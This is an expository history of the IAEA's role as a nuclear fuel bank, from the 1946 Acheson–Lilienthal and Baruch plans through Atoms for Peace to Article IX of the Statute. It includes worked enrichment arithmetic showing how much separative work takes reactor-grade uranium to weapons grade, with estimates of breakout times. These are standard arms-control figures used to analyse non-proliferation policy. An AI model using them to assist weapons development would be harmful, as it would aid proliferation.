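# The IAEA as a nuclear materials bank: from Article IX of its Statute to the Kazakhstan fuel reserve

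## Reactor fuel, enrichment and the idea of a nuclear materials bank

A nuclear materials bank is an international store of uranium or plutonium from which states can draw fuel for their reactors. The governments that founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in the 1950s meant it to be such a bank, and Article IX of its Statute lets member states hand over material for the Agency to store and pass on. But states bought fuel from one another, and the store stayed almost empty. In 2019 the Agency opened a reserve in Kazakhstan with the narrower purpose of serving as a last resort for states that lose their normal supply for political reasons. Since 2023 some writers on artificial intelligence have borrowed the idea, proposing that states pool computing power or place AI models in international custody.

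A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, so a state that makes its own fuel moves closer to a weapon whether or not it wants one. The case for a fuel bank is that fewer states might build such plants if an international body could promise them fuel reliably enough.

### From ore to fuel assembly

Natural uranium consists almost entirely of two isotopes, forms of the element that differ in their number of neutrons. About 99.3% is uranium-238 and 0.7% is uranium-235, which, unlike uranium-238, can sustain a chain reaction. The fissile materials are uranium-235, uranium-233 (which reactors make from thorium) and plutonium. The Statute's term for them, "special fissionable material", also covers any uranium enriched above the natural level of uranium-235.

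The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2021) sets out the steps from mine to reactor. A mill processes uranium ore into a concentrate called yellowcake. A conversion plant turns the yellowcake into uranium hexafluoride, a compound that becomes a gas when warmed, and an enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235 in that gas. A fabrication plant then converts the enriched uranium into powder, bakes the powder into ceramic pellets, loads the pellets into rods, and bundles the rods into fuel assemblies.

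Enrichment is the hard step, because the two isotopes are chemically almost identical and differ only slightly in mass. The physicist John Holdren describes the usual method in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026). Rotors spin the gas at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more, and the slightly heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, drift towards the wall. Gas from near the axis, which is a little richer in uranium-235, passes to the next centrifuge, while the poorer gas returns to the previous one. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant links hundreds or thousands of them in cascades.

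Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 is low-enriched uranium (LEU), and uranium with 20% or more is highly enriched uranium (HEU). Most power reactors run on LEU enriched to 3–5%. Weapon designers prefer about 90% or more, because a bomb made from less enriched uranium needs much more of it. Heavy-water reactors, a design that Canada developed, usually run on natural uranium, which needs no enrichment.

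A stock of LEU is normally stored as uranium hexafluoride in steel cylinders, and it must be made into fuel assemblies before a reactor can use it. The World Nuclear Association's *Conversion, Enrichment & Fabrication* notes that manufacturers design assemblies for particular types of reactor, to exacting specifications. A state that draws LEU from a bank therefore still needs a fabricator that makes the right assembly and a government willing to let that fabricator export it. Fabrication accounts for under 20% of the final cost of the fuel, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Fuel and its Fabrication*, but a reactor cannot keep running without it.

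Enrichment has the fewest suppliers of any step in the fuel supply chain. The US Geological Survey lists 416 power reactors in 31 countries and commercial fuel fabrication for export in 12. Three companies hold most of the enrichment capacity that serves foreign customers: Rosatom of Russia, the British-German-Dutch consortium Urenco, and Orano of France. According to slides from the World Nuclear University (2025), an industry training body, Russia has about 40% of world capacity, while Argentina, Brazil, Japan, India, Pakistan and Iran together have less than 1%. More than half of the countries with reactors have no enrichment plant of their own.

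### How much work enrichment takes

Two quantities describe an enrichment job: how much uranium goes in, and how much sorting the plant must do. Let F, P and T be the masses of the feed, the product and the depleted leftovers, which engineers call tails. Let f, p and t be the fractions of uranium-235 in each. Uranium neither appears nor vanishes in the plant, and the same holds for uranium-235 taken alone, so

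F = P + T

fF = pP + tT

and solving the pair for the feed gives

F / P = (p − t) / (f − t).

The sorting has its own measure, separative work. The physicist Paul Dirac laid the basis for it in 1941, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Separation Theory* recounts, by giving each mixture a "value" that depends on its composition. The value function is

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)),

which is zero for a half-and-half mixture and climbs as the mixture approaches either pure isotope. Separative work is the total value that comes out of the plant minus the value that went in:

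S = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f).

When masses are in kilograms, S is measured in separative work units (SWU). According to MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work*, a 2001 course handout, S is proportional to the total flow of material through an ideal cascade, and so to the energy and capital that the enrichment requires.

Making 1 kilogram of reactor fuel at 4.5% from natural uranium at 0.711%, with tails of 0.25%, requires (0.045 − 0.0025) / (0.00711 − 0.0025), or about 9.2 kilograms, of feed. The other 8.2 kilograms leave as tails. With these masses, the formula gives about 6.9 SWU. The operator can use more uranium to reduce the enrichment work. With tails of 0.3%, the same kilogram takes 10.2 kilograms of feed but only 6.2 SWU, which saves money when uranium is cheap and enrichment is expensive.

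The same formulas, with tails at 0.25% throughout, give the cost of going on to weapons material:

| Product | Starting material | Feed needed | Separative work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg at 4.5% | Natural uranium | 9.2 kg | 6.9 SWU |
| 1 kg at 90% | Natural uranium | 195 kg | 208 SWU |
| 1 kg at 90% | LEU at 4.5% | 21.1 kg | 63 SWU |

Making the 21.1 kilograms of LEU in the last row took 145 SWU, which is 70% of the 208 SWU needed for the whole route from natural uranium. So if a state has a store of ordinary reactor fuel, still in gas form, most of the enrichment work for a bomb has already been done. Holdren gets 71% for a slightly different case, enriching from 5% to 93% with tails of 0.3%.

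Counting atoms explains this result, even though 4.5% seems far from 90%. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 993 are uranium-238 and 7 are uranium-235. To bring those 7 up to 4.5% of the mixture, a plant must remove about 844 of the uranium-238 atoms. To reach 90%, it must remove nearly all of the remaining 149.

### Why a civil plant worries other states

Holdren also calculates that a 1,000-megawatt reactor uses about 20 tonnes of 5% LEU a year, and that enriching it takes 146,000 SWU, the output of some 2,900 modern commercial centrifuges. A simple gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of uranium into another, might need 50 kilograms of 93% uranium, or roughly 10,000 SWU. An implosion bomb, which squeezes its core with explosives, needs about half as much. On these figures, a plant that supplies one reactor could enrich enough uranium in a year for about 15 gun-type bombs or nearly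 30 implosion bombs.

Starting from LEU shortens the job further. By Holdren's figures, producing 25 kilograms of weapons uranium would take about 490 kilograms of 5% LEU, a fortieth of one reactor's yearly supply, and 1,450 SWU, which a plant of this size delivers in under four days. The whole job would take longer, because the operators would first have to rearrange the cascades or pass the material through them several times, and engineers would then have to turn the gas into metal parts. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) estimates that it takes three to twelve months to get from LEU to finished metal components, and seven to ten days from HEU that is already metal. Both estimates assume that the necessary plants exist and that the state has tested the process beforehand.

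A state with civil enrichment or reprocessing plants can make weapons material quickly, an ability called nuclear latency. It can have this ability without deciding to build a bomb, and its government may sincerely want only fuel. But its neighbours have to consider that the capability would outlast that government. Their judgement is harder because even a small national plant, which provides little fuel security, gives a state considerable latency. A plant with a tenth of the capacity above could not keep a single large reactor running, yet it could enrich enough uranium for nearly three implosion bombs a year.

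Plutonium is a second route to reactor fuel or a bomb, and every uranium-fuelled power reactor makes some. It forms when uranium-238 absorbs a neutron and turns into plutonium-239 over hours and days. The plutonium stays in the used fuel, mixed with intensely radioactive waste, until a reprocessing plant separates it chemically. It can then be mixed with uranium to make new fuel, usually with about 5% plutonium oxide, according to the IAEA's *Introduction to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*. The Agency's threshold for the possibility of making a nuclear explosive is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or HEU containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Holdren judges reprocessing more demanding and more dangerous than enrichment, and harder to hide. Unlike LEU, separated plutonium needs no further enrichment to be usable in a weapon, which makes it much more sensitive for any bank to store or return.

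LEU suits a bank better because a state without an enrichment plant cannot make a bomb from it. For a state with a plant, 70% of the work of enriching the same delivery to weapons grade has already been done. The safety of supplying LEU therefore depends on recipients forgoing enrichment plants, which the bank is meant to encourage.

### The Agency, its inspections and the treaty

The IAEA's Statute, which entered into force in July 1957, gave the Agency two tasks that are in tension: to spread the peaceful use of atomic energy and to ensure, so far as it can, that its help serves no military purpose. A secretariat under a Director General does the daily work. A Board of Governors of 35 countries makes the political decisions, including what to do about a state that breaks its commitments. In June 2026, for example, the Board told Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors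 verify it (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks*, Reuters).

Safeguards are the Agency's system of accounting and inspection for checking that no one diverts nuclear material to weapons. Operators keep books on their material, states report the totals, and inspectors compare the reports with what they count and measure on site. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved the material. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the Agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field in 2025, ran nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals. The Statute's clause on safeguards begins with materials and equipment that the Agency itself makes available, so inspection was a condition on the bank's own supplies from the start. The clause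 also lets states ask for safeguards on their other nuclear dealings, which is now by far the larger use.

The change came with the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT). It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other party agrees not to make or acquire nuclear weapons (Article II) and accepts safeguards on all its nuclear material in peaceful use (Article III).

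In the early 1990s undeclared material and activities came to light in states with full safeguards agreements, which showed the Agency how much such inspections could miss. Inspectors had concentrated on the sites that governments declared. The Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement whose model text dates from 1997, gives them more information and wider access so that they can also look for what a state has not declared. By the IAEA's count, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force in mid-2025, and 144 of them also had an Additional Protocol. Even with both agreements in force, the Agency needs time to evaluate a state. For 2025 it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 states and was still evaluating another 63 that had both agreements, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) from the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service.

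Safeguards can show that a centrifuge plant is enriching uranium to 5% today, and they deter cheating through the risk of early discovery, but even perfect inspection would not remove latency, because the plant could still produce 90% uranium later. The treaty does not forbid such a plant. Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, in conformity with Articles I and II, but does not mention enrichment or reprocessing. Governments that want these plants take the word "production" in the article to cover them. Their critics stress the requirement to conform with Articles I and II, and doubt that the article protects a plant with no plausible civil use. Article X adds to the worry because a party may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Three months is also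 the Agency's lower estimate of the time needed to turn LEU into bomb components.

The second paragraph of Article IV matters as much to a fuel bank. In it, all parties undertake to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses. A state without its own plant can cite this when it asks for fuel. But the paragraph specifies no quantity or price, and it obliges no particular supplier to sell.

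### Custodian, broker and guarantor

A body can try to fill this gap as a custodian, a broker or a guarantor, and people often call all three a "bank" without distinguishing them. A custodian holds material itself, so it needs a guarded store, legal title to the material, and money to buy or maintain the stock. A broker holds nothing and arranges transfers between a state that has material and a state that wants it. Brokerage is cheap, but it works only while the supplier is willing, and the supplier's conditions still apply to the fuel after the transfer. A guarantor promises that fuel will arrive if other sources fail. It may back that promise with its own stock or with contracts that require several suppliers to stand in for one another.

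The guarantor's role depends most on its rules for deciding whether a supply has failed for political reasons and which customers qualify. A supplier that cut off fuel may say that it was enforcing non-proliferation. If the supplier states control these decisions, a customer that already distrusts the market gains little from the guarantee. But suppliers have little reason to fill the store if customers can draw fuel on demand.

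The size of a bank's stock limits all three roles. The world's enrichment plants have a capacity of roughly 60 million SWU a year, enough for about 400 reactors of the kind in Holdren's example, and no one has a spare stock on that scale. A bank holding a few reactor loads can supply one or two customers during an interruption while they look for another supplier. It reassures everyone else, much as a deposit insurance fund reassures depositors even though it could never pay out every account at once.

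The bargain offers a state secure access to fuel if it does not build its own enrichment plant. Because of Article IV, giving up a plant must be voluntary. Some proposals include a formal renunciation, while others rely on the hope that reliable supply will make a national plant look like a waste of money. The bargain addresses only the fear of being cut off. A state that wants the option of building a bomb, or the standing and industrial skill that come with a plant, loses something that fuel deliveries cannot replace. Outsiders cannot easily tell these motives apart, since a government that wants that option has good reason to cite fuel security. A supplier could also break its promise in a day, and a state that had forgone enrichment would then need years to build a plant.

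## International ownership of fissile material, 1946 to 1953

Fuel guarantees are meant to persuade each state to give up its own enrichment plant. Under the first official plan for controlling atomic energy, states would not have faced that choice, because an international body would have owned every enrichment plant in the world.

The plan originated in Washington early in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. The previous November, the United States had joined Britain and Canada in declaring that there was no adequate defence against atomic weapons and that no nation could keep a monopoly of them. In January the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to propose controls, and Secretary of State James Byrnes needed a position for the American delegate. He appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, which passed the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, head of the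 Tennessee Valley Authority (a federal agency that built dams and power stations), chaired the group. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer supplied much of the thinking, and the other three were executives from telephone, chemical and electrical companies. In less than eight weeks they produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians call the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

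### Why inspection would not be enough

The consultants first considered, and then unanimously rejected, a treaty that would outlaw atomic weapons and send inspectors to enforce it. If governments ran plants that could serve either reactors or bombs, an inspector would have to judge what the operator intended to do with a lawful product.

Inspection posed serious practical difficulties. By one estimate, a single diffusion plant, which at the time enriched uranium by forcing it as a gas through porous barriers, would have needed 300 inspectors. They would have had to check people as well as meters, and to keep track of where scientists worked. Able engineers were unlikely to want a career auditing other people's work for signs of bad faith. A pure police force would not keep up with the technology, and its inspectors could not search effectively for a factory that worked on a principle unknown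 to them. But Barnard and colleagues gave most weight to the political problems. Foreigners questioning a nation's honesty every day, on its own soil, would cause constant incidents, and a government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong reason to cheat too.

Some of this is out of date, because the IAEA now monitors far more plants with far fewer people than the consultants thought possible. But their more basic objection still holds, because inspection does not remove a country's latent ability to build nuclear weapons.

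### The Atomic Development Authority

Every route to a bomb began with uranium, since even thorium becomes useful only when there is uranium to start with. Whoever controlled uranium would therefore control every later stage of production. Such control looked feasible because rich deposits of uranium and thorium seemed to occur in few places.

The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. They called an activity "dangerous" if it helped solve one of the three main problems in building a bomb: getting the raw material, producing enough uranium-235 or plutonium of the right quality, and making the weapon itself. By this definition, only the Authority would mine and refine uranium, enrich it, run the reactors that make plutonium and the plants that extract it, and do research on atomic explosives. "Safe" activities would stay open to states and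 companies, mostly under licence. They could use radioactive tracers in medicine and science, run small research reactors, and even run power reactors of 100 to 1,000 megawatts, provided the design left no room for uranium or thorium from which to breed new fissile material. The consultants expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to move, and they thought the Authority would have to lead the field to know where the danger lay. This was one reason for giving it its own laboratories.

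International ownership would mainly have simplified inspection. If only the Authority could mine uranium, any other mine would be a violation from the day it opened, whatever its owner said it was for, so inspectors would not have to follow the ore and prove misuse, as they would if states could mine for peaceful purposes. They would only have to look for activities that were banned outright, and the Authority's own geologists and engineers would do much of the searching in the course of their ordinary work. For suspicious sites that the Authority had no right to enter, the consultants suggested that it present its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could then ask the government concerned to let the Authority's staff in.

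The Authority would have been a custodian of nuclear material on a larger scale than any fuel bank attempted since. It would have kept title to its material and leased it out, and each lease would have given it a right of access to the reactor. The consultants estimated that every kilowatt generated in a licensed reactor would require about one more in the Authority's own reactors, which made the fuel. The Authority would therefore have generated about half of the world's nuclear electricity and supplied the fuel for the rest. A customer that quarrelled with it would have had no other supplier. The consultants recognized this problem and asked how the Authority should allocate material and at what price, but they left the answer to whoever wrote its charter.

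Licensed reactors were to run on "denatured" uranium-235 or plutonium, which is mixed with a substance that makes it unsuitable for a bomb but still usable in a reactor. The consultants, who worked under secrecy rules, did not name the substance. For uranium, the natural choice is uranium-238, which gives a mixture much like today's low-enriched fuel. The consultants thought that a state that diverted the fuel load of one power reactor might need two or three years to turn it into a few weapons. It would have to shut down the reactor, remove the radioactive waste and the denaturant from the fuel, and build a bomb plant.

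Doubts about denaturing came quickly. Within two weeks of publication, General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, convened the project's leading scientists to review how much safety it provided, according to the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a press release. Denaturing works for uranium if no state has an enrichment plant, as would have been the case under the Authority. It works less well for plutonium, because adding other plutonium isotopes makes a bomb harder to design but still possible. The IAEA's threshold applies equally to plutonium from ordinary power reactors.

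### Spreading the plants

In 1946 every large plant for making fissile material was in the United States. Other countries could either trust American intentions or start secret programmes of their own, and Barnard and colleagues thought neither course would last. They wanted the Authority to spread its enrichment plants, reactors and stockpiles across several countries to keep a strategic balance among them.

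The Authority could not have defended these sites, because a United Nations guard would have been only a token force against the host country's army. The plan relied instead on the seizure of a plant being an immediate and unmistakable sign to everyone of warlike intent, and on the other powers being able to respond in kind with similar plants within their own borders. To lengthen the warning, the Authority would keep its stocks small and, where it could, too dilute for bombs.

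The plan would have removed national ownership but spread nuclear latency, since each host country would have had plants capable of making bomb material within easy reach of its army. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the United Nations, estimated that a country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, while one that seized an Authority plant might need 12 months, or much less if it had prepared in secret. The scheme relied on those months of warning and on the knowledge that rivals could match whatever the seizing country built, though a country that hosted no plant would have had to rely on its allies.

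The order of the steps mattered as much as the outcome. Control of raw materials had to come first, including a worldwide geological survey that would have needed access to Soviet territory. American plants, stockpiles and bombs would pass to the Authority or be eliminated later, in stages to be negotiated. Acheson's committee stressed in its covering letter that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when the Authority began work. The consultants added that if the plan collapsed partway through, the United States would still be in a favourable position. They meant this to reassure American readers, but it could have the opposite effect on a Soviet reader. In a later UN General Assembly debate, a delegate complained that the Soviet representative had again quoted the covering letter out of context.

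### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, spoke on 14 June 1946. His speech, reproduced in the Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept most of the consultants' design, including the Authority, the split between dangerous and safe work, and the dispersal of plants. He was a little less strict about ownership, asking for "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities and making the treatment of mines depend on local circumstances. He also said the public seemed to have overestimated denaturing.

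Baruch's major addition was a proposal that the treaty set penalties, as immediate and certain as possible, for holding a bomb or the separated material for one, for seizing the Authority's property or wilfully obstructing its work, and for running a dangerous project without its licence. The United Nations Charter lets each of the five permanent members of the Security Council (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) veto enforcement measures, and Baruch wanted to remove that power for atomic violations so that no state could block the penalties. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the system of control, including the penalties, was working.

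There was a case for removing the veto. With perhaps a year between a seizure and a bomb, a long debate would be fatal, and a rule that the five strongest states could veto would bind only weaker ones. But it is doubtful that removing the veto would have made enforcement much stronger, because punishing a great power requires war or a credible threat of war, whatever the vote. The consultants had relied on warning, after which other states could act alone or together without anyone's permission. Baruch's version made a formal vote central to the scheme, in a body where Moscow expected to lose.

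Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with a draft convention that reversed the order of the American plan. States would outlaw the production and use of atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months, and pass laws within six months to punish violations. Two committees would study the exchange of scientific information and ways to prevent harmful uses. Gromyko said the veto "should be retained in any circumstances". *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a New Zealand newspaper report of the session (Papers Past), gives these terms and also records British, Chinese and Mexican support for the American side.

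Each government wanted the other to make the first concession. Gromyko's convention would have disarmed the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, and left each state to police itself. The Americans replied, as Western delegates would for years, that a ban without enforcement is only a promise. Under Baruch's scheme, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and handed over its uranium while the United States kept its arsenal through stages of unknown length, and a majority friendly to Washington would have judged any violation. *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (Nuremberg.media, 2021), an account sympathetic to Moscow, presents that majority as central to the Soviet refusal. The concern had some basis, since the Commission approved the essentials of the American plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union abstaining,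 according to a US government chronology in the ICAAD archive of nuclear documents.

A softer American offer would probably have failed too. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet papers, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister Molotov followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Restoring the veto would have removed one Soviet objection, but the Soviet government was already working on its own bomb and would have been no more willing to accept foreign ownership of its mines and reactors.

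Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had overseen wartime science in the United States and later sat on Acheson's committee, had expected the American lead to last three or four years at most, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. In November 1951 the Western powers still supported the majority plan unless a better one could be found, and the Soviet Union again responded by proposing a ban, according to another part of the ICAAD chronology. By August 1953 the United States and the Soviet Union had both exploded hydrogen devices. Each now had a stock of fissile material that no outsider had counted, so even a willing government could not have proved that it had handed everything over.

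### Eisenhower's pool

On 8 December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a much smaller plan to the General Assembly in *Atoms for Peace* (1953). The powers "principally involved" would jointly contribute uranium and fissile material from their stockpiles to an international atomic energy agency. The agency would store and guard this "bank of fissionable material", which would be designed to prevent surprise seizure, and would allocate the material to medicine, agriculture and above all electricity for regions short of power. The first deposits would be small, and the powers would settle the ratio of their contributions in private talks.

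The speech also had a disarmament purpose, because a kilogram in the bank is a kilogram that is not in a bomb. Eisenhower told the Assembly that the plan should "begin to diminish the potential destructive power of the world's atomic stockpiles". Whether it could do so is a matter of subtraction. If a country produces g kilograms of weapons material a year and deposits c, its military stock changes by

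g − c

and falls only when deposits exceed production. Suppose, with invented figures, that one power has enough material for 1,000 bombs and its rival enough for 200, and that each produces enough for another 100 a year. If both deposit 20 bombs' worth a year, both arsenals keep growing, by 80 instead of 100. If both deposit 120, both shrink by 20 a year, and after ten years the smaller power has nothing left while the larger still has 800. So the ratio that Eisenhower left to private talks would have decided whom the drawdown favoured, and equal deposits suited the United States, which by his own account had a great quantitative advantage.

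Compared with the plans of 1946, Eisenhower's proposed pool left nearly everything in national hands. Governments would keep their mines, enrichment plants, reactors and bombs, and would give the agency as much material as they chose. Eisenhower considered it the proposal's great virtue that the pool could begin without "a completely acceptable system of world-wide inspection and control". In Britain, The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1953) called the avoidance of disarmament, bans and inspection the whole point of the proposal. But no one could check whether the contributions were reducing national stockpiles. The agency could weigh what it received, but could not tell how much governments had kept or how fast they were replacing what they gave.

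American officials were unsure how much to claim for the proposal. Bechhoefer and Stein, two lawyers who had worked on the negotiations, wrote in *Atoms for Peace* (1957) that the original idea was to siphon material from military to civil use. In 1956 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, was still promising that fewer tons would go to weapons. But the US government had already stated, in a note that Secretary of State John Foster Dulles handed to Molotov on 1 May 1954, that it had not intended the proposal to control atomic weapons.

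Moscow agreed in December 1953 to private talks on the American proposal for an atomic pool, but it wanted a pledge not to use atomic weapons. Dulles cabled a Soviet draft of the pledge from the Berlin conference in January 1954. The Soviet government replied more fully that spring, after an American memorandum of 19 March, and the text of its reply survives with the CIA's *Pravda Article on Atomic Pool Proposal* (1954). It argued that if each country allocated only a small part of its material to the pool, most of the rest would still go into bombs, and that production was rising so fast that the deposits would not even slow the growth of stocks. It also argued that a pool might only create the appearance of restraint and would not stop an aggressor from using the weapons it had.

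The second argument was that spreading the reactors the pool was meant to fuel would add to the world's supply of bomb material. The reactors would make plutonium as they ran, and some could make more fissile material than they burned. The Soviet government concluded that the plan would intensify the arms race.

The CIA's analysts read the public version of this case, which *Pravda* printed on 29 May 1954, as propaganda from a government that feared looking obstructive. They may well have been right, but the case's physics was sound, and so was its arithmetic, since Eisenhower had promised only small deposits. The need for reprocessing means the danger would develop more slowly than the Soviet note implied. But while Eisenhower had described how the agency would protect material in its own store, he had offered no way to monitor that material, or the plutonium that reactors made from it,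 after it left.

Moscow never accepted the disarmament half of the proposal, according to a later American paper in the ICAAD archive, but it later cooperated on the civil half. So the negotiators who turned the pool into Article IX of the IAEA's Statute kept a store of material for peaceful reactors, without any agreement that contributions to it would deplete weapons stockpiles.

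## Article IX of the IAEA Statute and why states bypassed it, 1954 to 1970

American plans for the store changed twice before they became law, each time in response to the Soviet position on the talks. While the Soviet Union stayed out, the US government saw little point in placing its own uranium under international control. In November 1954 its ambassador to the United Nations, Henry Cabot Lodge, suggested that the agency act as a "clearing-house" for requests instead of taking custody of fissile material. In July 1955 the Soviet government agreed to join the negotiations and offered 50 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched form, and American interest in a bank revived. David Fischer, who took part in the negotiations and later directed the Agency's external relations, describes these changes in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997).

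Eight governments, most of them uranium producers, wrote the first full draft in 1955. They envisaged something like a trading company that would buy and resell nuclear fuel and equipment under a "General Manager". A group of twelve, now including the Soviet Union and India, revised the draft in early 1956. That October, a conference of 82 states approved the final text, which allowed the Agency to be either a custodian or a broker. Bechhoefer and Stein concluded that the drafters clearly contemplated a bank but left room for a clearing house.

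### The ten paragraphs

Article IX has ten lettered paragraphs. Their wording in the IAEA's current published text is the same as in the first British printing, *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1958).

Under Paragraph A, members "may" offer whatever quantities of special fissionable material they think advisable, on terms they agree with the Agency. Each member chooses whether to keep the material at home or, if the Agency agrees, to put it in an Agency depot. Paragraph B allows similar offers of source material, which means natural or depleted uranium and thorium, but lets the Board decide how much to accept. The Board had no matching right to refuse special fissionable material, and Fischer traces the difference to Eisenhower's hope of reducing weapons stockpiles.

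Paragraph C requires each member to tell the Agency the quantity, form and composition of the materials it is prepared to supply. Under paragraph F, the first notice is due within three months of joining, and later ones by 1 November each year for the year ahead. These paragraphs only require members to report, so a member that is prepared to supply nothing breaks no rule. But once a member has made an offer, it needs the Board's approval under paragraph E to change the amount.

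Paragraph D lets the Agency call on what members have offered. At the Agency's request, a member must deliver material "without delay" to another member. It must also deliver material to the Agency itself, but only what is "really necessary" for operations and research in the Agency's own facilities. On a plain reading, the Agency could direct a supplier's uranium to a customer but could not demand it to build a reserve. The Agency would have its own stock only if suppliers chose to store material in its depots. Paragraph G adds that the Agency specifies the place and method of delivery, checks the quantities and reports them to members.

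Paragraph H requires the Agency to protect the material in its possession against the weather, theft or diversion, damage (including sabotage) and seizure by force. The Agency must also distribute fissile material so that no country or region holds a large concentration. The consultants of 1946 had wanted to spread plants among the powers so that if one power seized a plant, its rivals could seize others. Article IX instead spreads the material, which limits how much any one host could seize. Paragraph I requires the Agency to acquire, as soon as practicable, whatever storage plant, physical protection, laboratories and staff housing it needs. Another article of the Statute specifies that "staff" includes guards.

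Paragraph J gives the Board control over how the material is used. A member can decide how much to contribute, but it cannot require the Agency to keep its material separate or, formally, choose the project that receives it. The first Board had 23 seats. Thirteen went to countries designated for their nuclear technology, uranium production or technical aid, and the General Conference, in which every member has a vote, elected the other ten. The leading nuclear powers could expect to keep their seats, but most decisions needed only a simple majority and no country had a veto.

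Two other articles cover payment. Article XIII requires the Board to reimburse a supplier unless the two agree otherwise, but sets no price. Article XIV requires the Board to set a scale of charges for customers, including uniform charges for storage and handling, that is high enough to cover the Agency's costs after any voluntary contributions. The receipts go into a separate fund from which the Agency pays its suppliers. In effect, the Agency would have resold materials at cost, although any surplus could go into a general fund. According to Fischer, the Board never drew up the scale because it had nothing to charge for.

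### What members offered and what moved

At the end of the 1956 conference, the United States announced that it would make 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235 available and would match whatever other members contributed before July 1960. The Soviet Union and Britain made much smaller offers. The three governments signed supply agreements with the Agency on 11 May 1959, on terms that the IAEA's *Supply of Nuclear Materials*, an article published that year, sets out:

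| Supplier | Uranium-235 | Price | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5,000 kg, plus matching | Published charges for American domestic users | 20 years |
| Soviet Union | 50 kg | Based on the lowest international prices at the time of delivery | Until one year after either side gave notice |
| Britain | 20 kg | No worse than for the British atomic authority's other foreign customers | Until the end of any year after 1960 in which Britain gave notice |

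These figures count only the uranium-235. The uranium containing it would be enriched to 20% at most, although Britain and the United States would allow more for research. Sterling Cole, the Agency's first Director General, said that the Agency could now draw on more than 5,100 kilograms. The three offers add up to 5,070 kilograms, and the total would rise to 5,140 if the United States matched the Soviet and British shares. Nearly 99% of either total was American.

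By Holdren's figures, a modern 1,000-megawatt reactor uses about a tonne of uranium-235 a year. The American offer would have fuelled one for five years, the Soviet offer for 18 days and the British offer for a week. Together, the offers were ample for the small research reactors most countries were then planning, but a modest reserve for a world expecting to run on nuclear power.

Canada, India, Portugal, South Africa and Ceylon (now Sri Lanka) offered source material. The United States promised to help the Agency find natural uranium and thorium if it needed them, and said it might give away up to $50,000 worth of material a year for research and medical treatment.

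Almost none of this reached the Agency itself. Fischer records it receiving only a few grams of fissile material, which the United States later gave to the Agency's laboratory. The Agency never built a depot or recruited guards. It did arrange some transfers between members, starting with three tonnes of natural uranium that Canada gave Japan in 1959, but few of its projects involved significant quantities. Fischer calls several articles of the Statute, including IX and XIII, dead letters. He was a former Agency official writing its anniversary history, so he had little reason to exaggerate the failure.

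### Plentiful uranium and few reactors

The drafters had expected states to come to the Agency because uranium was scarce, which is why uranium producers sat in the first negotiating group and why a country could earn a seat on the Board by mining. But by 1957 there was a glut of nuclear material, as Fischer recalls in *Looking back* (1987), and competitive nuclear power was much further off than Eisenhower had imagined, so even a full store would have had few customers.

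The Agency recognised both problems. In their report for 1958–59, its governors wrote that nuclear electricity was still too expensive to be attractive except in special circumstances. The IAEA article of 1959 said there was no danger of a general shortage of nuclear fuel, but argued that the Agency would still be needed because uranium deposits were unevenly spread and few countries could turn ore into fuel. Both reasons were sound, but the Agency owned no mine, enrichment plant or fuel factory, so a country without these would depend on the same few suppliers whether it bought from them directly or through the Agency.

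The glut was also less reassuring to buyers of enriched uranium than to buyers of natural uranium, because only a handful of governments could enrich uranium on a large scale. Supply was plentiful mainly because the United States was willing to sell. A buyer that feared a change in American policy had reason to want a reserve outside American control. The Agency could not provide one, since nearly all the material on offer was American and the United States could keep it at home until delivery. The 20-year agreement gave the buyer a legal argument if the United States refused to deliver, but no uranium to use in the meantime.

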